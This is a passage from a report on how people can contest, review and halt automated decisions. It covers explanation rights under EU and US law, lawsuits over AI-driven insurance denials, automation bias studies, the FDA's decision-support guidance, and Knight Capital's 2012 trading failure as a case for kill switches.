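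Article 86 also does not cover medical devices. The Act treats AI in many of them as high-risk because EU product legislation already regulates the device, but it lists that legislation in a different annex, to which Article 86 does not refer. A patient could use Article 86 to ask why triage software put her at the back of the queue, but not why the software in a regulated dosing device recommended ten times the right amount.

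### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

Since the 1970s, US lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender must send the applicant an adverse action notice with the specific, principal reasons for the refusal. The reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The notices are meant to make discrimination harder to hide and to help applicants correct mistakes or improve their credit.

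The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, issued two circulars on how this duty applies to complex models. In the first, from 2022, it said that a lender must still meet the duty when it uses a model it does not understand. It released the second in September 2023 and published it in the Federal Register the following April (CFPB, 2024). This one covers lenders that pick the closest reason on a standard form. If a model rejects applicants because of their profession, the CFPB reasoned, giving "insufficient projected income" as the reason would probably not satisfy the law. If a lender cuts a customer's credit limit because of where the customer shops, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague, and the lender would have to give details such as the type of shop.

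The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents listed in *Withdrawn Guidance*. The lenders' duty remained, because a circular only states the agency's interpretation of the law and cannot impose requirements. The wording about factors "actually considered or scored" comes from Regulation B and its official commentary. But the withdrawal removed the agency's worked examples of when an explanation is too vague, and its public commitment to enforce the duty by that standard.

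An April 2026 rule then removed the effects test from Regulation B but kept the notices. Under that test, a lending policy could be unlawful because it disproportionately harmed a protected group, even if the lender had not intended to discriminate.

A notice can give reasons that accurately reflect a score and still omit the entry most worth correcting, as the Shapley-based notice did. The lender also does not have to explain how a factor relates to creditworthiness.

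| | Refused loan | Drug dose | Gas valve |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Yes, if the score or model effectively decides | Only if no clinician makes a real decision | Normally no, since the system does not process the neighbours' data to decide about them |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Yes | Not if EU law regulates the software as a medical device | No, the article excepts critical infrastructure |
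| Regulation B (US) | Yes | No | No |

### Where these rights stop

All these rights concern decisions that have already been made. The GDPR does require companies to tell people in advance that they use automated decisions and to give some information about the logic behind them. This may help a person decide whether to apply, but it cannot reveal an error in a decision that has not yet been made.

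An explanation also covers only one person's case. Suppose a lender refuses applicants from one ethnic group twice as often as others because its model relies heavily on length of credit history. Each refused applicant may receive an accurate letter citing a short credit history, but cannot learn from it that refusal rates differ between groups. The effects test was a way to challenge this kind of policy. Without it, a challenge under Regulation B needs evidence that the lender treated people differently on purpose. European data protection authorities can look beyond a single complaint because they can demand all the information they need from a company, but the person who complained has no such power.

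Companies can resist disclosure even where the right applies. Since *Dun & Bradstreet*, a trade secret no longer justifies refusing all disclosure, but the applicant may see only what an authority or court allows. A company can also argue that the right invoked does not cover particular information. On 11 June 2026, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court ruled that general economic statistics used in a credit score are not personal data, so the ordinary right of access does not cover them. According to PPC Land's *Statistical credit score inputs fall outside GDPR, Austrian court rules*, however, the judges left open whether the agency must disclose the same statistics under Article 15(1)(h). The trade news site also reports that a German court in Wiesbaden ruled in an applicant's favour, ordering SCHUFA to explain the individual factors behind a score of 85.96%.

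The work of contesting a decision falls on the person it harmed. CK had to deal with an authority, a city administration and several courts over a contract worth €120 a year. In a second case, decided on 11 June 2026, the Austrian Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026) overturned a judgment in favour of a man who had asked a credit agency for information in April 2021. A mail-order company had looked up his score in 2019, and the lower court had found that a poor score could lead to an automatic refusal to let a customer pay by invoice or in instalments. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof held that there must be a concrete automated decision that affected him, not just a possible effect, and that the lower court had not established one. More than five years after his request, the dispute was still open. The requirement to show a concrete decision follows from the wording of the GDPR, but it is awkward for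 applicants, who may not know whether a score decided anything until somebody explains what happened.

Finally, an explanation alone does not undo the harm a decision has caused. Even if CK wins outright, Dun & Bradstreet will have to explain its scoring to her, but the phone operator will not have to give her a contract. The GDPR gives people separate rights to correct their data, go to court and claim compensation. The Court of Justice regards the right of access as a way to help people use those rights, but using them can require further proceedings.

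Article 22 can do more because it governs the decision itself. In August 2024, the privacy group noyb complained about an Austrian energy provider that had rejected a customer within minutes based on an automated credit score from the agency KSV1870. The data protection authority ordered disclosure and imposed immediate restrictions on the processing, according to PPC Land's *Austrian authority rules credit scoring fully automated decisions unlawful*. Such restrictions protect later applicants who never ask for an explanation.

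### Denied care and the nH Predict lawsuit

A US lawsuit over care for older patients shows how much depends on whether people contest a decision. In November 2023, the families of two deceased members of Medicare Advantage plans sued UnitedHealth Group. These private health plans provide the benefits of Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65. According to the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), the families allege that the company and its subsidiary naviHealth used an AI program, nH Predict, to deny coverage in violation of the members' insurance agreements. The dispute concerns post-acute care, which is care after a hospital stay, for example in a nursing facility.

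According to Zachary (2026), in *Your Denial Doesn't Have to Be Correct*, the plaintiffs allege that more than 90% of appealed claim denials and more than 80% of appealed refusals to authorise care in advance were reversed. Their original complaint also alleged that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. If these figures are right, 10,000 denied claims would lead to 20 appeals and at least 18 reversals, and the other 9,980 denials would stand without review.

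In September 2026 social media posts turned the first figure into a "90% error rate", and *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* (Potter, 2026) pointed out that the story was old. The reversal rate among appeals also does not give the error rate among all denials, because patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. It does not separate the tool's errors from those of the staff who used it, either. It does suggest that many patients with winnable cases never appealed. Medicare Advantage plans already have to give written reasons when they deny coverage. A better explanation might persuade some more patients to appeal, but someone who is ill and about to lose a place in a nursing facility may not have the strength or the time.

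The plaintiffs allege that nH Predict overrode physicians. *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* quotes a spokesperson for UnitedHealth's Optum division, who told the trade publication Becker's that the tool is a guide to the care a patient may need and that the company does not use it to make coverage decisions. Explaining how nH Predict calculates its output would not resolve this disagreement, which is about what the staff did with the output.

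So far the courts have decided which claims may proceed and what evidence the company must produce. In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim allowed only some of the claims to proceed, according to Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*. UnitedHealth then asked to exchange evidence in stages, but Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins refused in September 2025, partly because this would cause delay and duplicate work. On 9 March 2026 Elkins ordered the company to produce documents, granting the plaintiffs' requests wholly or partly in six of seven categories, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*.

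UnitedHealth needed another month to comply, until 29 April, because some of the records went back nearly nine years, its lawyers said in a filing quoted in InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*. The court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) later reset the plaintiffs' deadline for expert evidence on whether the case can proceed as a class action to 14 September. In August the two sides were still arguing over which defences UnitedHealth could raise. The plaintiffs want damages for members who overpaid for their insurance, and their *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) opposes a late attempt to invoke the filed-rate doctrine, which generally bars claims that challenge prices filed with a regulator. As of late September 2026, nearly three years after the families sued, no court had ruled on whether the denials were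 wrongful.

The plaintiffs have already obtained more through litigation than a right to an explanation would have given them. In *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*, the law firm ArentFox Schiff sees the March order as a sign that courts may compel insurers to disclose how such tools work. Internal documents can show how staff used a prediction and what managers knew, for thousands of patients at once. But getting them took more than two years and a team of lawyers, and the two members whose families brought the case had died before it began.

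### Why reasons still matter for correcting decisions

Some philosophers think explanations matter little if a system is accurate enough. Alex London, for example, points out that doctors have long used effective treatments without knowing why they work, and argues that choosing an explainable system over a more accurate one can leave diseases undiagnosed. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, argues that reasons are needed even if only outcomes count. An accurate system does not guarantee accurate final decisions, because people have to work with its output and organisations have to correct mistakes afterwards.

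The argument from correction is more relevant to legal rights. A decision can be wrong because of faulty data, missing information or bad reasoning. To challenge the data, a person mainly needs to see them. But someone who accepts every fact in the file may still dispute the conclusion, and Buijsman sees no good substitute for an explanation then. Other researchers have proposed letting people suggest an alternative decision rule and testing it against the system's own. Buijsman replies that this is hard when nobody knows where an opaque system's decision boundaries lie. A rule is also not better just because it gives the complainant the desired result.

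A company could instead publish a system's goals, error rates and biases. Buijsman agrees that this would help people object to the system as a whole, but it would not help the victim of a single mistake by a system that generally works well.

Buijsman is less confident that explanations help developers repair a faulty model. Developers often have few options beyond retraining it on different data, and he admits that the hope of targeted fixes may be partly wishful thinking. He also concedes that if an opaque system produces better results overall, the argument from outcomes no longer counts against it. Since current methods do not explain complex models well enough, a strict requirement to explain them would keep these models out of high-risk work. Buijsman therefore proposes a weaker requirement that somebody be able to explain the final decision, even if nobody can explain the AI system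 that assisted with it.

One of his examples is a health insurer that uses AI to screen claims. If a claim scores highly enough, the insurer pays it automatically, and staff check only a sample of these payments. Employees assess all other claims without AI assistance and approve many of them, so every refusal is made by a person who can give reasons for it.

If the allegations about nH Predict are true, that insurer did nearly the opposite, and its software drove refusals. The screening design costs more because staff have to examine every doubtful claim properly, and people with doubtful claims wait longer. It also works only if staff form their own view, and knowing that the software declined to approve a claim may be enough to influence them. Still, it deals with the problem when the decision is made, so the patient doesn't have to extract reasons from a model later.

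### Justification in place of explanation

Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) argue in *Justifiability and AI* that the debate has focused on the wrong kind of reason. Drawing on the philosophy of action, they distinguish a motivating reason, which is what actually moved someone to act, from a normative reason, which is a consideration that makes the act right or permissible. They think methods such as LIME and SHAP, which are meant to provide motivating reasons, fail to do so. In their view, people affected by a decision are owed normative reasons, which an organisation can provide without examining the model's internal workings.

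Their main example is a queue for kidney transplants. Tom, a Black patient in his twenties and in good health, is 57th of 100. All 50 white patients, who are older and in poor health, are ahead of all 50 Black patients. Telling Tom which inputs lowered his ranking would not make the queue acceptable. Somebody has to defend the ranking on moral grounds, such as need, the chance of a successful transplant and the irrelevance of race. A fully transparent system could also deserve no trust. Babic and colleagues imagine a simple and otherwise fair allocation rule that cuts a patient's chances by a tenth for driving a red sports car, and anyone who understood that rule would trust it less.

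Babic and colleagues compare justification to an appeal in court. An appeals judge examines whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound, without trying to find out what the trial judge was thinking. In their view, an organisation may likewise work out its justification after the decision, as long as the reasons are good. They would not require a justification for every output. They see little point in justifying a financial algorithm's individual trades, but they think people have a strong claim to a justification when an organisation distributes something scarce, such as medical care. For cases in between, they see room for a system in which people can apply for one.

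This proposal covers what explanation rights tend to miss. A bank would have to defend its cut-off, and an insurer would have to defend a pattern of denials as well as individual ones. The proposal also fits the idea of accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum, because Babic and colleagues want humans to do the moral reasoning and consider the people responsible for an unjustified decision blameworthy. They recognise that an organisation might use justifications merely to placate people, but they reject placating people as a reason for having justifications.

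The comparison with an appeal is weaker than it looks, though, because appeals judges can leave the facts alone only once a trial has established them with both sides present, and an automated refusal usually involves no such hearing. A bank may have an excellent policy on heavy borrowers and apply it to someone whose credit file wrongly shows heavy borrowing. The refusal is then wrong even though the policy is justified, and the applicant can discover the mistake only by learning what the bank's system actually used. Discrimination raises a similar problem, since a lender may refuse an applicant on a forbidden ground even when it had good grounds for refusing. Babic and colleagues accept that a trial judge's real motive would matter if there were evidence of a bribe, but treat this as an extreme exception. Errors in credit files are much more common than bribed judges, and the law on both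 sides of the Atlantic calls for the reasons that an organisation actually applied.

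## Whether a human reviewer can catch a wrong decision in time

Many organisations show an AI system's output and reasons to an employee who must approve each decision before it takes effect. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls this a human in the loop. A human on the loop monitors the system and intervenes in exceptional cases, while a human over the loop sets its objectives and reviews its overall performance. Lawmakers rely heavily on human oversight. For example, Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems.

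### What a reviewer needs

A nurse who receives a recommendation for ten times the right dose can be expected to stop it only if she has:

- enough time to examine the case before the drug is due
- information that does not come from the software
- the competence to judge what that information means
- the authority to refuse
- no reason to fear a penalty for refusing

An explanation can't replace independent information, because it is based on the same data as the recommendation. Suppose somebody recorded a baby's weight as 70 kg instead of 7 kg. The software might recommend ten times the right dose and accurately give the patient's weight as the main reason. That reason would seem sensible to a reviewer who saw only the screen, but a nurse who could see the baby would know the weight was wrong.

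Formal authority to overrule the software also does little good if reviewers are penalized for using it. If the hospital counts late doses against the nurse but gives her no credit for stopping wrong ones, she has an incentive to approve whatever the software recommends.

### Automation bias

Even a reviewer with time and authority may show automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. In *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) distinguishes two kinds of error that result. Giving the tenfold dose because the software recommended it is an error of commission. Failing to give a drug the patient needs because the software did not suggest it is an error of omission. Requiring a reviewer to approve each recommendation does little to prevent omissions, since there is no recommendation to review.

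*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestions were wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The AI was simulated, so these figures do not predict the error rate in a real clinic. However, users would have more reason to distrust a product that was wrong this often than a good one.

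The effect also occurs outside medicine. In a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen, participants judged the files of defendants awaiting trial, with or without an algorithm's risk score. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* reports that the score did not make their decisions more accurate and in some conditions widened racial disparity. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people also defer more when an output is harder to check. This is a problem for human review, because organisations often buy AI for work that is hard to check.

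### An experiment with a biased model

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations keep clinicians from being misled by a bad model. In the study, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure. They judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease had caused the failure.

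Each clinician judged two cases without AI and six with it, according to McKnight's Senior Living, a trade publication. A standard model made the predictions for three of those six, and a model that the researchers had deliberately biased made them for the other three. The Hospitalist reports that 226 clinicians saw the predictions with explanations based on the patient's images, and 231 saw the predictions alone.

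Jabbour and colleagues found that diagnostic accuracy rose 4.4 percentage points above the baseline with a standard AI model and its explanations. Accuracy fell 11.3 points below the baseline with a biased model, and explanations did not significantly reduce that loss.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that these explanations highlighted the biased models' reliance on irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The clinicians therefore had the clue they needed, but an explanation can reveal a fault without helping the reviewer, who must also recognise the fault and know what to conclude from it. The clinicians were answering a survey and could not examine a patient, which may have made the biased predictions harder to reject. The study predates the written explanations that language models now produce,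 which may be easier to interpret than a highlighted scan.

### Trials with newer explanations

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) report a more favourable result in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They gave 101 US radiologists 20 real cases, each with a short description and at least one scan, with no time limit. One group worked without AI. The other three received advice from OpenAI's GPT-4, with its mistakes left in, in different formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

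| Advice from the model | Accuracy compared with no AI | How often radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | +5.0 points (not significant) | 25.0% to 30.6% |
| Ranked list of five | +2.5 points (not significant) | 63.3% to 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | +12.2 points | 30.4% |

The ranges in the last column depend on whether the explanation that came with the wrong diagnosis was correct. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were also 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw little or no explanation. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that such reasoning helps doctors spot the model's errors, whereas a list of five diagnoses may look complete and discourage them from considering others.

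The evidence that the reasoning helped radiologists catch errors is weaker than the overall gain suggests. Those who saw it followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw little or no explanation. Some of the gain may have come from better advice, because GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it gave only a diagnosis. The advantage remained when the researchers adjusted for whether the advice was correct. It disappeared when they kept only cases in which every format was right or every format was wrong, although this removed some of the cases where the advice mattered most. The model alone was also more accurate than any group of radiologists.

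Other studies have found smaller benefits or none. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI predictions. Adding an explanation raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant further gain. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, the models' lists of possible diagnoses helped less experienced doctors but not specialists. Biased answers markedly reduced the benefit, and step-by-step reasoning did not restore it.

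Reviewers may do better if they do part of the work before seeing the model's answer. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 low-confidence questions, of which the AI had answered 76 wrongly. Seeing the model's leading answers helped people when the AI was right but brought no meaningful gain when it was wrong. This imbalance did not appear when people instead answered smaller parts of each question without seeing the model's answers. A hospital could apply this by asking nurses to enter the dose they expect before the software shows its own. However, delaying the software's advice to avoid biasing reviewers may also make it less helpful. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic suggestions helped doctors most when they arrived before the doctors had formed a view, and did little afterwards.

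### Loan officers who overruled an algorithm

The best evidence for human review aided by explanations comes from lending. In *The Power of Disagreement*, Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025) ran a field experiment in which evaluators and an algorithm assessed loan applications together, varying how much information the evaluators had about the applicant and whether they could see the algorithm's rationale. Joint decisions were better than those made by either the people or the algorithm alone.

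Lu said in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) that the algorithm was already highly accurate and that the gains came from a fairly small number of cases in which people corrected its mistakes. Showing evaluators the algorithm's rationale made their disagreements with it more selective but not much more frequent. Evaluators were most useful when they noticed that the algorithm's reasons contradicted one another. The collaboration reduced wrongful refusals without significantly increasing the number of loans to people who later defaulted.

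In *1 + 1 > 2?*, Lu and Zhang describe a related experiment at a large Asian microloan company. Evaluators improved significantly when they had both explanations and extensive information about the applicant. This supports the requirement for independent information, since evaluators need something to check the algorithm's reasons against.

Disagreeing too often made decisions worse, and simple arithmetic shows why. Let $e$ be the share of the algorithm's decisions that are wrong, $c$ the share of those that the reviewer corrects, and $o$ the share of correct decisions that the reviewer wrongly overturns. For a choice between approving and refusing, review reduces the total number of errors only if

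$$c\,e>o\,(1-e)$$

If the algorithm is wrong in 20% of cases and the reviewer catches half of these errors, review reduces the total number of errors as long as the reviewer overturns fewer than 12.5% of the correct decisions. If the algorithm is wrong in only 2% of cases and the reviewer still catches half of the errors, the limit falls to about 1%. As models improve, reviewers have to become more careful about when they intervene. This calculation treats all errors as equally harmful, but a bank might accept more errors overall if review prevented the most harmful ones.

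Reviewers also need a reason to look at the explanation. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as loan officers and decided on real $10,000 loans. When explanations revealed that the AI penalised non-white or female borrowers, participants were more likely to override its profit-maximising recommendation. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, they sought the predictions and avoided the explanations. This avoidance faded when the explanations were framed as purely financial, which suggests that participants were avoiding uncomfortable knowledge about discrimination. A bank can therefore give its loan officers excellent explanations but discourage them from reading any by tying their pay to repayment.

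### The FDA's test and urgent decisions

US law uses a clinician's ability to check a recommendation to help decide which software counts as a medical device. Clinical decision support software is exempt from device regulation if it meets four criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as the trace from a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
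3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
4. Its purpose includes enabling the professional to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that they do not rely primarily on them.

The FDA explained how it interprets these criteria in non-binding guidance on 29 January 2026. To support independent review, it recommends that the software or its labelling identify the intended users and patients, list the inputs, and describe in plain language how the developers built and tested the algorithm. It also recommends that the output identify relevant unknowns, such as missing or corrupted data. For the baby whose recorded weight was wrong, a warning about the unexpected value could be more useful than an explanation of how it affected the dose.

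According to the FDA, software for critical, time-sensitive decisions cannot meet the independent-review criterion, because clinicians are unlikely to have enough time to check the basis for its advice. For example, the agency would regulate a tool that uses near-real-time measurements to predict death during an operation and prompt immediate action. It does not intend to enforce device requirements for a tool that estimates a patient's risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant, if clinicians use it for planning and review its output. Software that fails the criterion can still be allowed, subject to the rules for medical devices.

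The law firm Covington notes in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the FDA moved the limit on time-critical software from the third criterion to the fourth without clarifying when a decision is time-critical. A developer of dosing software may not know whether a decision counts as time-critical if a nurse has an hour to check the dose.

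The FDA cites one conference paper from 2004 for its statement that urgency increases automation bias. The idea is plausible, but the newer trials do little to test it. For instance, the radiologists who benefited from step-by-step reasoning could take as long as they wanted.

A more serious weakness is that the test concerns what the software is intended to make possible. The FDA says developers may sometimes need to test usability, but the criterion does not require them to show that clinicians actually catch wrong recommendations. In Jabbour's experiment, clinicians could see what the biased model was relying on, and their accuracy still fell.

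### Denials at 1.2 seconds each

Review can also become a formality. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported on the US health insurer Cigna's PXDX system. The system checked whether Cigna accepted the test or procedure on a claim for the patient's diagnosis. If not, a company doctor signed the denial. Internal documents showed that over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 denials took about ten seconds.

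Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It denied that PXDX let doctors reject claims without examining them, and said it had created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings. It also said these reviews took place after treatment, so they did not stop patients from receiving care.

PXDX's rule was easy to understand, and Cigna could have accurately told every patient that the test was not on the list for their diagnosis. That explanation would not have supplied the judgement that the doctor's signature implied. Cigna refused to cover a $350 blood test that had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency in one patient, himself a doctor. It upheld the denial on appeal because his records showed no earlier deficiency. An independent reviewer eventually found the test medically necessary, and Cigna paid. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal such denials, and the plaintiffs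 in the nH Predict lawsuit allege an even lower rate.

The incentives favoured speed. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, roughly the price of many of the tests. It had been cheaper to pay small claims than to review them. Removing most of the review work made these claims worth denying. Cigna also sent its medical directors monthly scorecards showing how many cases they had handled.

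Proper review at this volume would take many more people. If $V$ is the number of cases a month, $m$ the minutes spent on each and $h$ the hours a month that one person can spend reviewing, the number of reviewers needed is

$$N=\frac{V\,m}{60\,h}$$

Cigna's figures imply about 150,000 denials a month. Assume that each doctor can spend 120 hours a month on reviews.

| Time per case | Hours of review a month | Doctors needed |
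|---|---|---|
| 1.2 seconds | 50 | Fewer than 1 |
| 2 minutes | 5,000 | 42 |
| 10 minutes | 25,000 | 209 |
| 30 minutes | 75,000 | 625 |

Checking a random 5% of cases for ten minutes each would take only 11 doctors. This could show that the system makes too many mistakes, but 142,500 patients a month would still receive unchecked denials. An organisation that promises human review of every decision should therefore be able to state how many decisions it makes, how many reviewers it has and how long they spend on each case. If the reviewers don't have enough time for that many decisions, a regulator can see, without examining the model, that the review is nominal.

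California has since passed *SB 1120* (2024), which prohibits software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another licensed health professional competent in the clinical issues may decide that care is not medically necessary, and they must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. An insurer that denies a request must also give the treating provider the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible. In May 2025, the California Department of Insurance repeated these limits for health insurers in *Use of Artificial Intelligence, Algorithms and Other Software Tools in Utilization Management* and told them to keep their tools open to inspection.

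The law still lets software approve care, so an insurer could use the screening design that Buijsman describes. The law also sets no minimum time per case and no limit on how many cases a doctor may decide. A doctor who signs 50 denials in ten seconds could not plausibly have considered 50 medical histories, but an insurer could give its doctors two minutes per case and argue that they had considered everything required. Inspectors would need to find out whether the doctors opened the files, how long they spent on them and how often they disagreed with the software.

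### Financial regulators' doubts

Banks have similar difficulties with generative AI. In February 2026, industry participants told the Bank of England that the human-in-the-loop model was breaking down as generative systems and AI agents moved into core processes (Jakubowski, 2026, *BoE told ‘human-in-the-loop’ model is breaking down as AI scales*). In May, Alexander reported that officials at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally, also had doubts (2026, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*). They considered it more important for firms to retain overall accountability. They warned that checking individual outputs is an inadequate way to manage the risks of generative AI, and that firms should assign responsibility for the integrity of the whole process.

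This puts responsibility on people who can change the process, instead of on an employee who sees one output at a time. A senior manager can reduce the number of cases, hire more reviewers or withdraw the system, while a loan officer with a long queue usually cannot. Making a manager responsible gives them a reason to find out whether reviewers can catch wrong decisions, although it does not catch those decisions by itself.

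Human review remains a reasonable control for decisions that are slow, rare and reversible. Slow decisions leave time to gather independent information, and rare ones let the reviewer spend an hour on each. If the reviewer misses an error in a reversible decision, it can be corrected later. Large business loans often meet these conditions, although a refusal can do lasting damage to a firm that needs money quickly. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) recommends that a loan officer or risk manager have the final say on AI-assisted credit decisions. That person can consider circumstances such as a recent job change or temporary hardship, and can pause the system if they find systematic bias. Such review would be difficult for a lender that approves thousands of small loans online within seconds.

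Reviewing rare decisions is also different from watching for rare errors. A committee that considers one large loan a month can examine each one afresh. But an employee who has approved a thousand correct recommendations in a row may no longer expect the next one to be wrong, and a more accurate system makes such runs longer.

More engineers could check more commands to the gas valve, but each check would take just as long. If the valve has to move within five seconds and an engineer needs a minute to compare the pressure readings, the review will finish too late however many engineers are on duty.

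## Stopping a system while it is running

To halt a running system, a person or device has to notice that it is going wrong and stop it before many more decisions take effect, but nobody has to check every decision. A person would still be too slow to stop the five-second valve command. But most automated systems make the same kind of decision repeatedly. A fault that causes one wrong decision will usually cause another when a similar case arrives, so the errors continue while somebody works out an explanation of the first one.

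The harm done before a halt, $H$, is roughly

$$H=r\,h\,(t_{\text{detect}}+t_{\text{decide}}+t_{\text{stop}})$$

Here $r$ is the rate of wrong decisions and $h$ is the average harm each one does. The three times are how long people take to notice the problem, to decide to stop the system, and to actually stop it. Suppose a lender's model wrongly refuses 20 people a day. If the lender notices after 90 days and takes another ten to decide what to do, it will wrongly refuse 2,000 people, even if switching off the model takes only a moment. If it noticed after 30 days, the number would fall to 800. The formula gives only an estimate, because the rate can change and later errors may do more harm than earlier ones.

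### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, the US broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a fault in the software that sent its orders to the stock market. The software was not AI, but it acted far too fast for anyone to review its decisions. The account below comes from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order with which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) settled its case against the firm.

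Knight's router split each customer order into smaller ones and sent them out until it had filled the original. In the days before the loss, Knight installed new code on the router's servers, but a technician missed one of the eight, and nobody checked. That server still contained Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the code and did not retest Power Peg. The new code reused the signal that had once activated Power Peg, so when 212 customer orders reached the eighth server, it sent small orders for each of them without stopping.

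In about 45 minutes this produced more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or roughly 89,000 trades a minute. The average loss was about $115 per trade, so even a perfect explanation of one trade would typically have covered only about that much of the total. Losses averaged just over $10 million a minute. At a constant rate, stopping the system after five minutes would have held the loss near $50 million. The rate probably rose during the incident, in which case an early stop would have saved even more.

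Knight could have detected the problem before it lost anything. From 8:01 a.m., an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. When the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a limit of $2 million. But their monitoring tool did not display the limit, sound an alarm or block further orders, and it fell behind when trading was heavy.

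The technology team then looked for the cause while the router was still connected to the market. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, evidently because they suspected the most recent change. This made matters worse, because incoming orders now activated Power Peg on those servers too. If they had disconnected the router first, the same mistake would have cost them little.

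Knight had no procedure for halting the router when it behaved abnormally, although it already had an automatic shutdown for some strategies of one trading group. The SEC concluded that technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. It brought the case against the firm, not the technicians, and Knight agreed to pay $12 million without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2013). The order thoroughly explains what happened, but it appeared more than 14 months after the loss.

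### How a halt works

TechTarget's *Why businesses need an AI agent kill switch* compares a kill switch for AI to the red emergency-stop button beside a factory machine. An organisation also has to decide in advance what should trigger a stop, who may order it and what happens to the work in progress.

A trigger can be a measurement or a person's judgement. Measuring the system's effects is often best, because it requires no theory of what has gone wrong. The SEC noted that Knight could have compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. That comparison would have exposed the fault even if nobody had remembered Power Peg.

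Somebody must have the authority to act on the trigger. If a technician needs a director's permission to disconnect a system, the time to reach the director is part of $t_{\text{decide}}$. An automatic trigger removes that delay, but the organisation should still name the person who chose the trigger and is accountable for it.

Engineers can stop a system by switching it off or by disconnecting only its outputs. Disconnecting the outputs is often better, because engineers can then watch the faulty system without letting it do more harm. They also have to deal with actions the system has started but not finished, such as a drug order that a nurse has received but not yet carried out.

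Stopping a system should leave the equipment in a safe state, where neither the system nor whatever it controls does further harm. That state can be difficult to identify. For example, a supply valve on a gas line should usually close when its controller fails, but a relief valve that prevents an explosion may have to open. The organisation should also decide beforehand what someone must establish before restarting the system. Otherwise, people may make that decision under pressure to resume business.

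The table shows how this could work for the three running examples.

| | Loan model | Dosing software | Gas valve controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Refusals rise well above their usual rate | Nurses reject several doses in a day | Pressure passes a fixed limit |
| Who or what acts | The credit risk manager | Any nurse for one patient, the chief pharmacist for the hospital | A separate automatic device, or any operator |
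| What the halt disconnects | The model from the refusal letters | The software from the drug orders | The controller from the valve |
| Unfinished actions | Hold letters not yet sent | Check doses ordered but not given | Reverse a movement already under way |
| Safe state | Applications wait for a loan officer | Clinicians set doses themselves | The supply valve is shut |
| Condition for restart | A test on past applications | The pharmacist finds and corrects the fault | An engineer inspects the valve and controller |

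The EU's AI Act requires that people overseeing a high-risk system be able to stop it, but this ability is of little use if they don't know when to use it.

### The power to cancel every order

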